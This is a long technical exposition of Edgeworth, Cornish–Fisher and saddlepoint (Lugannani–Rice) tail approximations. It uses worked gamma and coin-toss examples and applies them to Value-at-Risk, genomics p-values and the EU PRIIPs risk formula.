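A lattice variable, such as a count, takes values at equal spacing h. The distribution function of a sum of n such variables jumps at each possible value by about h·φ(z)/(σ√n). These jumps are of the same order as the skewness correction, and any continuous approximation has an error of at least half the jump's height near each one. *Normal approximation and smoothness for sums of means of lattice-valued random variables* (2013) credits Esseen with showing that the expansion for identically distributed lattice terms must include a discontinuous term of size 1/√n. This term serves the same purpose as the continuity correction, which moves the threshold by half a step.

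The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the exact probability of at least 65 heads is 0.001759. A normal approximation evaluated at 65 gives 0.00135, 23% too low even though the skewness is zero. Evaluating it at 64.5 gives 0.00187, 6% too high, and adding the kurtosis term lowers this to 0.00179. The remaining error comes mostly from the variance. Sheppard's correction, an old adjustment for rounded data, subtracts h²/12 from the variance, where h is the spacing between possible values. Kolassa develops the parallel with lattice expansions in his chapter *Edgeworth Series*. Here h is 1, and using a variance of 25 − 1/12 with the matching adjustment to the fourth cumulant gives 0.001759, correct to the digits shown.

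### What a uniform bound leaves open

The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but a user has one particular n. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2021), in *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion*, work out numerical bounds for the formula with only the skewness correction. Their bounds have order 1/√n for terms with finite fourth moments and improve to order 1/n for sufficiently smooth distributions. In the smooth case with identically distributed terms, the leading part is

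(0.195·K4 + 0.038·λ3²)/n

where K4 = λ4 + 3 is the ordinary kurtosis. For exponential waiting times, K4 = 9 and λ3 = 2, so the leading part is about 1.9/n. With ten terms this is 0.19, or 38 times the true P(X > 20) and 27,000 times the true P(X > 30).

The bound is the same at every threshold. When the true tail probability is smaller than the bound, the theorem does not rule out that it is zero or many times the estimate. Guaranteeing even the order of magnitude of a one-in-a-million probability this way would take about two million terms or more. The theorem does not prove that the actual error is much smaller than the bound, though it may be; at 20, the skewness formula is off by 0.0017.

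Derumigny and colleagues show how this affects ordinary one-sided tests of a mean. They call a bound uninformative when it exceeds the test's nominal false-positive rate, and they allow distributions with kurtosis up to 9. For a 1% test, the best existing bound on the error of the normal approximation is uninformative up to n = 59,389. Their Edgeworth-based bound for smooth distributions lowers this threshold to 27,945, and to 1,062 when the skewness is zero. For a 10% test with skewed data, their bound is weaker than the existing one and is uninformative up to n = 1,468 instead of 593. The n needed for the existing bound to be informative grows as the inverse square of the nominal rate, so at a rate of one in a million it is about six trillion.

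### Why more polynomials do not fix the exponent

The failure at 30 involves more than a loose bound. For large z, the highest powers in the density's bracket are

1 + γ1·z³/6 + (γ1·z³/6)²/2

These are the first three terms of the power series for e^(γ1·z³/6). The expansion approximates an exponential change in the density by a short polynomial, which works only while γ1·z³/6 is not much larger than 1. In the gamma example, this exponent reaches 1 at z = 2.1. It is 3.3 at x = 20 and 27 at x = 30, where the exponents from higher cumulants also matter.

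For exponential waiting times, we can compare the exponents exactly. If the threshold is (1 + u) times the mean, then z = u√n. Apart from slowly varying factors, the true tail falls like e^(−n(u − log(1 + u))) and the normal tail like e^(−nu²/2). At x = 30, where n = 10 and u = 2, the true exponent is −9.0 and the normal one is −20. This difference gives a factor of about 59,000, which accounts for almost the whole discrepancy of 56,000. The Edgeworth polynomial supplies a factor of only 340.

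Adding more terms to the sum can make the approximation more or less accurate, depending on how the threshold changes with n. The table compares n = 10 with n = 40, using the four-cumulant formula.

| Threshold | n | Exact tail | Edgeworth estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 3.16 | 10 | 0.00500 | 0.00553 | 11% too high |
| z = 3.16 | 40 | 0.00255 | 0.00261 | 2% too high |
| Twice the mean | 10 | 0.00500 | 0.00553 | 11% too high |
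| Twice the mean | 40 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 24 times too low |

At a fixed number of standard deviations, the estimate improves as the theorem states. At a fixed multiple of the mean, z grows like √n. The necessary correction then grows exponentially in n while the polynomial grows only like a power of n, so the relative accuracy is lost. *Tail approximations for the Student t-, F-, and Welch statistics* (2014) states that Edgeworth expansions improve on the normal approximation but remain inaccurate in the tails, where saddlepoint approximations can be very accurate. The saddlepoint method first tilts the distribution to get the exponent right, and then expands.

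### Very small p-values

Genomics researchers need tail probabilities of this kind from small samples. A study may measure a million features in ten subjects and test each one. To keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with a million tests each p-value must fall below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A permutation test cannot produce a p-value that small, because ten subjects in two groups of five allow only 252 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252.

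Gerlovina, van der Laan and Hubbard (2017), in *Big Data, Small Sample*, measured how inaccurate the usual approximations are in this setting. They took ten independent gamma variables with shape 3 and tested whether the mean was below its true value of 3, using the t-statistic (the sample mean minus 3, divided by its estimated standard error). For numbers of tests ranging from 1 to 1,048,576, they found the cut-off that each approximation gives for an overall error rate of 5%, then used the true distribution of the statistic to compute the actual error rate at that cut-off.

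With Student's t distribution, the standard choice, error control virtually disappeared above about a thousand tests. The actual error rate was near 100% at 1,024 tests, which means that a cut-off meant to have a tail probability of 0.00005 actually has one of about 0.001 or more, at least 20 times as much. The relevant tail is the left one, although the data are skewed to the right. Samples with a high average usually contain large observations that also inflate the estimated standard error, which keeps the t-statistic down. Gerlovina and Hubbard show that this skews the t-statistic to the left.

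The Edgeworth expansions did much better from the first correction onward, and with three or four corrections the actual error rate was well below 5%. Gerlovina and colleagues call this a promising direction for data analysis.

The formula in their article, which uses a normal curve as its base, does not reproduce that improvement. For 1,024 tests, the cut-off is about −6.6 under Student's t distribution. Under the normal-based expansion, it is about −4.5 with one correction and about −5.9 with four, using the polynomials that Gerlovina and Hubbard published later. A cut-off closer to the centre can only admit more false positives. The calculation may have used Student's t distribution as the base instead, though this isn't mentioned in the article. In the later paper, Gerlovina and Hubbard suggest this combination as a possible direction for extreme tails.

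The study also favours the expansion by using the exact cumulants of the gamma distribution, which an analyst would have to estimate from ten observations. An error rate well below 5% shows that the cut-off is cautious, but it doesn't show that the tail estimate is accurate. The evidence against Student's t distribution in this setting is therefore much stronger than the evidence for Edgeworth p-values near 10⁻⁸.

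### Success near the centre

The case for the Edgeworth expansion rests on its use in confidence intervals and ordinary tests, rather than in rare-event estimation. These intervals and tests need probabilities such as 0.025 or 0.05, and at that level a small absolute error is also a small relative error. Peter Hall's 1992 book *The Bootstrap and Edgeworth Expansion* used the expansion to explain the bootstrap, which approximates the distribution of a statistic by recomputing it on samples drawn with replacement from the data.

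The t-statistic shows how the explanation works. Its distribution function is

P(T ≤ x) = Φ(x) + (λ3/(6√n))·(2x² + 1)·φ(x) + terms of order 1/n

A normal approximation omits the skewness term, so its error has order 1/√n. The bootstrap distribution has the same expansion with the sample skewness in place of λ3. The sample skewness typically differs from λ3 by an amount of order 1/√n, and the skewness term has another factor of 1/√n, so the bootstrap's error has order 1/n. If the statistic is not divided by the standard error, the leading normal term depends on an estimated variance, and the bootstrap's error stays at order 1/√n. Gregory (2025), in *STAT 824 Lec 09 slides annotated*, states both rates under Cramér's condition.

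Hall warned that the Edgeworth view doesn't provide all the information one needs about the bootstrap. Wood (2000), in *Bootstrap relative errors and sub-exponential distributions*, quotes this warning and adds that the view's key limitation is its focus on absolute error. Hall had already studied relative error in *On the relative performance of bootstrap and Edgeworth approximations* (1990). Simulations usually showed the bootstrap outperforming an explicit Edgeworth correction, which was puzzling if the bootstrap merely supplied the same correction. Hall found that the two are equivalent out to a certain distance in the tail, beyond which the bootstrap is markedly better. In the extreme tail, either can be better, depending on the sign of the skewness.

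## Cornish–Fisher quantiles and Value-at-Risk

The Edgeworth formula turns a threshold into a tail probability. Banks and fund managers usually start with a probability, such as 1%, and want the loss that a portfolio will exceed with that probability over a day or a month. This loss is the portfolio's Value-at-Risk, or VaR. If L is the loss, the 99% VaR is the 99% quantile of L, the threshold v for which P(L > v) = 1%. Amédée-Manesme, Barthélémy and Maillard (2017) point out in *Computation of the Corrected Cornish–Fisher Expansion using the Response Surface Methodology* that VaR does not measure how far beyond v the loss may go.

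Edmund Cornish and Ronald Fisher worked out in the late 1930s how to correct a normal quantile with cumulants.

### Inverting the Edgeworth expansion

In this section z is the standard normal quantile for the chosen tail probability p, so that 1 − Φ(z) = p. The unknown w is the threshold that X exceeds with the same probability, in standard deviations from the mean. The four-cumulant Edgeworth formula for the distribution function is

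Φ(w) − φ(w)·[q1(w) + q2(w)]

with q1 = (γ1/6)·He_2, of order 1/√n, and q2 = (γ2/24)·He_3 + (γ1²/72)·He_5, of order 1/n. Set this equal to Φ(z), write w = z + a + b with a of order 1/√n and b of order 1/n, and expand everything around z. The terms of order 1/√n give a = q1(z). The terms of order 1/n give

b = q2 + q1·q1′ − z·q1²/2, evaluated at z.

*A Sheet of Maple to Compute Second-Order Edgeworth Expansions and Related Quantities* (2018) states the same relation with the opposite sign convention for the polynomials. Substituting the Hermite polynomials gives the Cornish–Fisher formula:

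w ≈ z + (γ1/6)·(z² − 1) + (γ2/24)·(z³ − 3z) − (γ1²/36)·(2z³ − 5z)

The first term is the normal quantile, the second corrects it for skewness, the third corrects it for kurtosis, and the last is a second-order effect of skewness. The last term is only cubic in z because the z⁵ from the He_5 polynomial in q2 cancels the z⁵ from −z·q1²/2.

### The gamma example

For the sum of ten exponential waiting times, with γ1 = 0.632 and γ2 = 0.6, the terms are:

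| Tail probability | Normal quantile | Skewness | Kurtosis | Squared skewness | Total | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.576 | +0.594 | +0.234 | −0.237 | 3.167 | 3.162 |
| 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.340 | +1.880 | +1.718 | −1.576 | 6.363 | 6.325 |

In the original units, the second estimate puts the threshold at 30.12 instead of 30. A 0.6% error in a quantile is not comparable with an error in a probability, because a small shift in the threshold changes a tail probability considerably. Solving the Cornish–Fisher formula for the probability at x = 30 allows a fair comparison. The result is 7.75 × 10⁻⁶, which is 9% too high, while the Edgeworth estimate from the same four cumulants was 160 times too low. At x = 20 the errors are 1% and 11%, respectively.

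The quantile scale helps because the necessary correction is much smaller there. At 30 the normal quantile has to move from 4.34 to 6.32, an increase of less than 50%, but the same move changes the normal tail probability by a factor of 56,000. The polynomial in the Edgeworth formula has to supply that whole factor, while the one in the Cornish–Fisher formula supplies only the shift in the quantile, which Φ then turns into an exponential change in probability.

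The fifth cumulant adds three terms, which MathWorld's *Cornish-Fisher Asymptotic Expansion* lists. At the smaller probability they are 1.55, −4.15 and 2.56, which sum to −0.05 and bring the estimate to 6.317. This near-cancellation is peculiar to the gamma family, where every cumulant depends on the skewness.

The Cornish–Fisher formula is less accurate for the sum of five of the waiting times minus the sum of the other five. This difference also has variance 10 and excess kurtosis 0.6, but its skewness is zero. At tail probability 0.005 the formula gives a quantile of 2.81 standard deviations (exact 2.78), and at 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ it gives 6.06 (exact 5.50). The true probability of exceeding 6.06 standard deviations is about a quarter of the intended probability.

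Jaschke (2001), in *The Cornish-Fisher-Expansion in the Context of Delta-Gamma-Normal Approximations*, explains the general pattern. If w is a polynomial in z of degree d with leading coefficient c, the approximating density falls off roughly like

exp(−½·(w/c)^(2/d)).

A quadratic therefore produces an exponential tail, and a cubic produces a heavier one. Both of these sums have exponential tails. For the gamma variable, the cubic coefficient is only 0.0028, so the quadratic term dominates well past z = 4. The symmetric variable has no quadratic term and a cubic coefficient of 0.025, so the estimate overshoots. The gamma result is therefore good evidence that the algebra is correct, but rather weak evidence that the estimate is accurate for other distributions.

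### When the quantiles fall out of order

A 99.9% VaR can't be smaller than a 99% VaR, but the formula sometimes gives one that is. To see when, differentiate it:

w′(z) = A·z² + (γ1/3)·z + B, with A = γ2/8 − γ1²/6 and B = 1 − γ2/8 + 5γ1²/36.

The quantiles rise with the probability level everywhere if this quadratic is never negative, which requires A and B to be nonnegative and γ1²/9 ≤ 4AB. Solving for γ2, the permitted values lie between

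4 + (11/9)·γ1² ± 4·√(1 − γ1²/6 + γ1⁴/1296)

and they exist only when the skewness is at most 6(√2 − 1), about 2.485, in size.

| Size of γ1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.485 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest γ2 | 0 | 0.39 | 1.57 | 3.58 | 6.54 | 11.55 |
| Highest γ2 | 8 | 8.22 | 8.88 | 9.92 | 11.24 | 11.55 |

This region is much larger than the one where the Gram–Charlier density stays positive, in which the skewness could not exceed 1.049. The gamma example still falls outside the larger region, because its excess kurtosis is 0.6 and the minimum at its skewness of 0.632 is 0.624. Every other gamma variable also falls outside, because γ2 = 1.5·γ1² throughout the family and the lower limit is about 1.56·γ1² for small skewness.

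The violation is harmless here because the estimated quantiles decrease as z increases only for z between −19.2 and −6.1, in a lower tail with probability below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. In practice, the harm depends on where the quadratic is negative. With zero skewness and an excess kurtosis above 8, it is negative at z = 0, in the middle of the distribution, and a user should then distrust the whole curve.

### Entered and resulting cumulants

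Didier Maillard warned of a second pitfall in *A User’s Guide to the Cornish Fisher Expansion* (2012). Users treat γ1 and γ2 in the formula as the skewness and kurtosis of the distribution they are building, but that distribution's actual skewness and kurtosis are generally different.

The formula can be read as a recipe for a random variable: draw a standard normal Z and compute W = w(Z). The Gram–Charlier density had exactly the cumulants that went into it, but W does not. Its variance is

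1 + γ2²/96 − γ2·γ1²/36 + 25γ1⁴/1296

and for zero skewness its fourth moment is

3 + γ2 + 7γ2²/16 + 3γ2³/32 + 31γ2⁴/3072.

(The printed version in Amédée-Manesme and colleagues has 2/32 in place of 3/32, among other slips.) Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis that W really has:

| Entered γ2, with γ1 = 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
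| Resulting excess kurtosis | 0.75 | 1.45 | 4.06 | 8.11 | 43.2 |

For nearly normal variables, the skewness and excess kurtosis entered into the Cornish–Fisher expansion are close to those of the resulting distribution. In the gamma example, the inputs are 0.632 and 0.6, and the resulting values are 0.638 and 0.611. The gap is large when the excess kurtosis is a few units, as is common in financial returns.

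Maillard's remedy is to solve for the parameters that produce the desired skewness and kurtosis, enter those, and rescale W to the right variance. For example, the difference of two independent exponential waiting times has skewness 0 and excess kurtosis 3, so the kurtosis parameter to enter is 1.65.

| Tail probability | γ2 = 3 entered | γ2 = 1.65 entered, rescaled | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.75 | 3.18 | 3.26 |
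| 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.9 | 8.95 | 7.89 |

The correction removes most of the error, but the threshold in the far tail is still 13% too high because no choice of coefficients gives the cubic the right shape there.

Solving the two equations numerically each time is slow, so Amédée-Manesme and colleagues fit polynomials that give the input parameters directly from the desired skewness and kurtosis.

### Sorting the quantiles

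Rearrangement corrects quantiles that are out of order. In *Rearranging Edgeworth-Cornish-Fisher Expansions* (2007, published 2010), Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon evaluate the approximate quantile at a fine grid of equally spaced probability levels and sort the values into increasing order. The sorted curve is the exact quantile function of W, so sorting does not change the cumulants of W and is easy to combine with Maillard's correction.

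They prove that when the true curve is increasing, sorting never increases the average error or the average of any higher power of the error. If the approximation falls over some stretch where the true curve rises, sorting strictly reduces the average squared error. They prove this by repeatedly swapping two values that are in the wrong order, which never increases the total error.

Their test case is the mean of n very skewed gamma variables with shape 1/16. At n = 4 the mean has skewness 4 and excess kurtosis 24, far outside the monotone region. Sorting reduces the largest error of the Cornish–Fisher quantile over the range they examine from 1.53 to 0.49 standard deviations, and the average error from 0.24 to 0.09. At n = 32 the largest error is already 0.07, and sorting makes no difference to two decimals.

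Chernozhukov and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on average but not necessarily at any particular point. An average over probability levels gives everything beyond the 99.9% level a weight of one in a thousand, so the theorem is of little use for estimating that tail. They also describe a weighted version that can emphasise the tail.

### Portfolios that contain options

The most thorough numerical tests concern delta-gamma portfolios. Market moves, such as changes in exchange rates and share prices, form a normal vector Y, and the change in the portfolio's value is a quadratic function of Y. The linear coefficients are the portfolio's deltas, and the quadratic coefficients are its gammas, which come mainly from options because their prices respond nonlinearly to market moves. A bank knows these coefficients, so if the covariance matrix of Y is given, it can compute the cumulants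 of the change in value from an exact formula without estimating anything else.

Two comparisons from 1999 had different results for Cornish–Fisher. Jaschke reports that Pichler and Selitsch tested five VaR methods and recommended Cornish–Fisher with six moments. Mina and Ulmer compared it with Johnson transformations (which fit a curve from a flexible family to four moments), numerical Fourier inversion and Monte Carlo sampling. They found Cornish–Fisher "extremely fast", but it gave "unacceptable results" for one of their four sample portfolios.

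Jaschke looked for the worst case. He took portfolios with a single risk factor, scaled them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and varied the curvature from one extreme to the other. At one end is (1 − Y²)/√2, the position of an option seller who loses from any large market move. At the other is (Y² − 1)/√2, the buyer's side. The normal approximation is worst for the seller, with an error of 1.66 standard deviations in the 1% quantile. Working out the two extremes with four cumulants gives:

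| Position | Exact 1% quantile | Normal | Cornish–Fisher | Cornish–Fisher, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | −3.98 | −2.33 | −4.20 | −4.20 |
| Buyer | −0.71 | −2.33 | −0.04 | −0.69 |

The formula removes most of the error for the seller, but for the buyer it puts the 1% quantile almost at the mean, when the true loss is 0.71 standard deviations. Sorting removes nearly all of the buyer's error. Jaschke finds that four cumulants keep the error within 0.1 standard deviations over a fairly wide range of less extreme curvatures. Using eight or sixteen cumulants makes the formula more accurate near the normal distribution but less reliable far from it. He also proves that the underlying Edgeworth series diverges for every delta-gamma portfolio with nonzero curvature.

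He also tested two real portfolios from Bankgesellschaft Berlin on two dates each, using 928 risk factors. The four-cumulant VaR agreed with Fourier inversion to about two millionths of a standard deviation. This was an easy test because the largest skewness was 0.093 and the largest excess kurtosis 0.012, so the skewness term moves the quantile by only 0.07 standard deviations. The speed advantage was modest. Computing four cumulants took 0.03 to 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.05 to 0.30 seconds for the matrix decomposition used in Fourier inversion.

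Jaschke argues that errors from the quadratic model can be much larger than those from the Cornish–Fisher formula. He gives the example of a seller of digital put options, which pay a fixed amount if a price falls below some level. If the probability of that is just over 1%, the 99% VaR can approach 9.95 standard deviations. If someone dropped the quadratic model and gave the Cornish–Fisher formula the exact cumulants of that loss, a skewness of 9.8 and an excess kurtosis of 95, the resulting VaR would be −4.7 standard deviations, a large gain. The formula has no built-in warning, so the user has to check that the skewness and kurtosis lie in the region where it is valid.

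### Hedge funds and the EU's rule

A fund with enough data could estimate its VaR directly from its past returns. Amédée-Manesme and colleagues point out that doing so at the 99.5% level in the EU's insurance rules would take at least 204 monthly returns, or 17 years. Many hedge funds have much shorter records, which made a formula based on four moments attractive. Favre and Galeano applied it to hedge funds in 2002 under the name "modified VaR". Portfolio Optimizer's *Corrected Cornish-Fisher Expansion* traces the method to Zangari's work of the 1990s and reports that in practice it works well only for distributions close to normal.

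EU law prescribes the formula for some retail products. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017) sets out how firms must calculate the risk class printed in the key information document of a packaged investment product, a category known as PRIIPs. For products whose value follows an underlying price by a constant multiple, with or without leverage, the amended text on EUR-Lex (2022) requires

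VaR = σ√N·(−1.96 + 0.474·γ1/√N − 0.0687·γ2/N + 0.146·γ1²/N) − 0.5·σ²N

where σ, γ1 and γ2 describe the log return over one period and N is the number of trading periods in the recommended holding period. The constants are the Cornish–Fisher polynomials at z = −1.96, so this is the 2.5% quantile of the return. The powers of N are those for a sum of N independent returns. The last term is the average log return of a price that is not expected to rise or fall.

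Firms then convert the result into a "VaR-equivalent volatility",

(√(3.842 − 2·VaR) − 1.96)/√T,

with T the holding period in years. This is the annual volatility at which a product with normal log returns would have the same VaR, and it determines the market-risk class.

Scaling by N removes most of the correction for long holding periods. For daily returns with skewness −1 and excess kurtosis 10, the bracket is −2.98 over one day and −1.974 over five years of 250 trading days, the latter within 1% of the normal value. The rule therefore amounts to a normal approximation for a fund with daily prices and a horizon of several years. Its accuracy then depends on whether daily returns are independent, and large market moves tend to cluster, which slows the approach to normality.

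The formula is in the technical standards under the PRIIPs Regulation. The Council and the European Parliament approved amendments to that regulation in June 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EC call for advice to ESMA requesting technical advice*.

### Estimated skewness and kurtosis

All the errors so far come from the formula, since the cumulants were exact. A fund manager has to estimate the cumulants from past returns, which adds an error that a better formula cannot remove.

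For n independent observations from a normal distribution, the standard error of the sample skewness is about √(6/n) and that of the sample excess kurtosis about √(24/n). Multiplying these by the coefficients in the Cornish–Fisher formula gives the error they cause in a quantile, in standard deviations:

| Returns in the sample | Error at probability 1% (z = 2.33) | Error at 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ (z = 4.34) |
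|---|---|---|
| 60 (five years, monthly) | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| 500 (two years, daily) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,250 (five years, daily) | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The first two rows use the smallest monthly and daily samples that the EUR-Lex text allows. At the 1% level the error is tolerable. At the rarer level, sixty returns give a quantile of 4.3 with a standard error of 2. Leaving out the correction would be far more accurate here because the data are normal. The coefficients of γ1 and γ2 grow like z² and z³, so sampling error grows quickly in the far tail, where the corrections matter most.

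Sampling error is also larger for heavy-tailed returns than for normal ones. A single daily return six standard deviations below the mean, among 500 returns, adds about 6⁴/500 = 2.6 to the kurtosis and −6³/500 = −0.43 to the skewness. If the other 499 look normal, that day raises the estimated 99% VaR from 2.33 to about 3.2 standard deviations. The estimate drops back when the day leaves the sample, though the fund's risk may not have changed. The standard error of the kurtosis depends on the eighth moment, which is infinite for returns with a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so the √n rule fails for them.

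Even estimating variances and covariances from 250 days of data introduces error into a 99% VaR. Using simulation, Jaschke puts this error at about 0.1 standard deviations for a linear portfolio and 0.3 for one with substantial curvature, and concludes that computing the quantile to more than two decimals is pointless. By that standard, the four-cumulant formula is accurate enough for a 99% VaR when the distribution is close to normal. Its errors would also be hard to detect from outcomes. Over 250 days, losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR two or three times, and five or fewer exceedances occur about 96% of the time. If the true exceedance rate were 2%, twice the intended rate, five or fewer would still occur about 62% of the time.

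For credit portfolios, whose losses are very skewed, *Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory* (Martin, 2012) uses the whole cumulant generating function instead of only the first four cumulants.

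## The saddlepoint approximation and the Lugannani–Rice formula

The Edgeworth and Cornish–Fisher formulas start from a normal curve centered at the mean and lose accuracy as the threshold moves away from the mean. The saddlepoint approximation first reweights the distribution so that the threshold x becomes the mean. It then applies a normal approximation there, where it is most accurate, and undoes the reweighting exactly. This requires K(t) itself at a point away from zero. A user who knows only four cumulants has to guess K(t) there, which adds error.

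### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting multiplies a density f(y) by e^(ty) and rescales the result to have total area 1:

f_t(y) = e^(ty − K(t)) · f(y)

A positive t shifts weight towards large values. The tilted distribution has cumulant generating function K(t + s) − K(t), with s as the new variable, so its r-th cumulant is the r-th derivative of K at t. In particular, its mean is K′(t) and its variance is K″(t). Since a variance is positive, K′ always increases, and the equation

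K′(t) = x

has at most one solution. That solution is the saddlepoint.

In the gamma example, K(t) = −10·log(1 − t) and K′(t) = 10/(1 − t), so the saddlepoint is t = 1 − 10/x. Tilting turns each exponential waiting time with mean 1 into one with mean 1/(1 − t). For x = 20 the saddlepoint is 0.5 and the tilted waiting times average 2. For x = 30 it is 2/3 and they average 3, so the mean total is now 30, which was a rare value before tilting.

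### Daniels's density formula

Rearranging the definition of the tilted density gives an exact identity:

f(x) = e^(K(t) − tx) · f_t(x)

At the saddlepoint, x is the mean of the tilted distribution. A normal curve with variance K″(t) has height 1/√(2πK″(t)) at its mean, and putting this in place of f_t(x) gives the formula that the statistician Henry Daniels published in 1954:

f(x) ≈ e^(K(t) − tx)/√(2πK″(t))

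The approximation affects only the tilted density f_t(x). The exponential factor, which the Edgeworth polynomial could not reproduce in the far tail, is exact. A 1% error in f_t(x) therefore causes a 1% error in f(x), however small f(x) is.

The Edgeworth expansion from the earlier section shows how large that error is. At the centre of the tilted distribution He_3 is 0, so the skewness correction of order 1/√n disappears. He_4 is 3 and He_6 is −15, so the corrections of order 1/n multiply Daniels's formula by

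1 + λ4/8 − 5λ3²/24

where λ3 and λ4 are now the skewness and excess kurtosis of the tilted distribution.

For the gamma variable, the tilted distribution has the same shape for every t, so Daniels's formula is 0.84% too high at every x. The correction factor, 1 + 0.6/8 − 5 × 0.4/24 = 0.9917, reduces the error to 0.004%. Martin observes that the formula's relative error is also constant for a single exponential waiting time, at about 8% too high, even though an exponential density is very different from a normal one.

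### The contour integral

The name "saddlepoint" comes from another derivation, which Martin prefers because it extends more easily to tail probabilities. The inverse Fourier transform expresses the density as an integral along a vertical line in the complex plane:

f(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ e^(K(s) − sx) ds

The line may cross the real axis at any point where K is finite. Along the real axis, K(s) − sx has its minimum at the saddlepoint t. Along the vertical line through t, it has a maximum there, so the surface is shaped like a saddle. On most other vertical lines the integrand oscillates and its parts largely cancel. On this line it is concentrated near t, where it behaves like

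e^(K(t) − tx) · e^(−K″(t)·y²/2) at s = t + iy.

Integrating over y gives Daniels's formula again.

### A tail formula with a pole

Integrating the density over all values above x introduces a factor 1/s:

P(X > x) = (1/2πi) ∫ e^(K(s) − sx) ds/s

This holds when the line crosses the real axis to the right of zero. The simplest approximation treats 1/s as the constant 1/t. It is easiest to write with two new quantities:

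- w = √(2(tx − K(t))), with the sign of t
- u = t·√K″(t)

The result is then φ(w)/u. This is reasonable far from the mean, with errors of 17% at x = 20 and 8% at x = 30 in the gamma example. But 1/s has a pole at s = 0, where it becomes infinite, and the saddlepoint approaches this pole as x approaches the mean. The formula gives an impossible probability of 1.20 at x = 11, and infinity at the mean, x = 10.

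### Removing the pole

Robert Lugannani and Stephen Rice solved this problem in 1980. Kato, Sekine and Yoshikawa (2013), in *Order Estimates for the Exact Lugannani–Rice Expansion*, set out the derivation. They replace s by a new variable v, chosen so that the exponent becomes exactly quadratic:

K(s) − sx = v²/2 − wv

The point s = 0 then corresponds to v = 0, and the saddlepoint corresponds to v = w. The factor ds/s becomes (s′/s) dv, where s′ is the derivative of s with respect to v. Near zero s is proportional to v, so s′/s has the same pole as 1/v. Splitting it into two parts isolates the pole:

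s′/s = 1/v + (s′/s − 1/v)

The integral with 1/v is exactly the normal tail probability 1 − Φ(w). The part in brackets has no pole, so replacing it by its value at the saddlepoint is safe. There s′/s equals 1/u, and the result is the Lugannani–Rice formula:

P(X > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(w) + φ(w)·(1/u − 1/w)

For the gamma variable, the full calculation is:

| | x = 20 | x = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5 | 0.6667 |
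| K(t) | 6.931 | 10.986 |
| tx | 10 | 20 |
| w | 2.477 | 4.246 |
| K″(t) | 40 | 90 |
| u | 3.162 | 6.325 |
| 1 − Φ(w) | 0.006619 | 1.0885 × 10⁻⁵ |
| φ(w)·(1/u − 1/w) | −0.001622 | −3.758 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Estimate | 0.004997 | 7.127 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact | 0.004995 | 7.122 × 10⁻⁶ |

The errors are 0.04% and 0.07%. At x = 30 the Edgeworth formula with six cumulants was too low by a factor of 4.8. Kato and colleagues also give the next term of the expansion, which brings both errors below 0.01%.

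John Robinson proposed a different tail formula in 1982. It treats the whole tilted distribution as normal and integrates the weight that undoes the tilt:

P(X > x) ≈ e^((u² − w²)/2) · (1 − Φ(u))

This has no pole either, but the tilted skewness still causes an error, most of which the Lugannani–Rice formula removes. The table compares the three.

| Threshold | Exact | φ(w)/u | Robinson | Lugannani–Rice |
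|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.3405 | 1.204 | 0.377 | 0.3405 |
| 20 | 0.004995 | 0.00586 | 0.00540 | 0.004997 |
| 30 | 7.122 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.68 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.127 × 10⁻⁶ |

### At the mean and on a lattice

At the mean itself t, u and w are all zero, and the Lugannani–Rice formula contains a difference of two infinities. Expanding u and w for small t shows that 1/u − 1/w approaches −γ1/6, where γ1 is the ordinary skewness. The value to use at the mean is therefore

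P(X > μ) ≈ 1/2 − γ1/(6√(2π))

which is also what the Edgeworth formula gives there with three cumulants. For the gamma variable it is 0.45795, and the exact value is 0.45793.

The formula is hard to compute accurately very close to the mean. At a millionth of a standard deviation away, 1/u and 1/w are both about a million and differ by only 0.1, so rounding errors can swamp the difference. Stojmirović and Yu (2010) use the formula to test whether a group of genes has unusually high scores. In *Robust and accurate data enrichment statistics*, they recommend rearranging its terms near the mean. Another solution is to use the small-t expansion there.

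The formula needs one change when X is a count. Undoing the tilt for a continuous variable involves integrating e^(−ty) over the distance y beyond the threshold, which gives 1/t. For whole numbers, the integral becomes a sum, which gives 1/(1 − e^(−t)). Replacing the t in u with 1 − e^(−t) therefore gives a formula for P(X ≥ x). For at least 65 heads in 100 tosses, it gives 0.001761, and the exact probability is 0.001759. The continuous version at 65 gives 0.00128, which is 27% too low.

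### When the relative error stays bounded

The gamma distribution is a favourable test because tilting does not change its shape. Far into the tail, the error of the Lugannani–Rice formula approaches the 0.84% error of Daniels's formula and never exceeds it. At x = 100, where the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻³¹, the formula's result is 0.23% too high.

The sum of five exponential waiting times minus the sum of five others is a harder case. Here K(t) = −5·log(1 − t²), and the shape of the tilted distribution changes with t. At x = 20, or 6.3 standard deviations, the exact probability is 8.39 × 10⁻⁷ and the Lugannani–Rice estimate is 8.43 × 10⁻⁷, an error of 0.4%. As x grows, the tilt shrinks the subtracted waiting times and stretches the others, so the shape approaches that of a gamma distribution for the sum of five exponentials. The relative error therefore levels off at 1.7%, the error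 of Daniels's formula for that gamma distribution.

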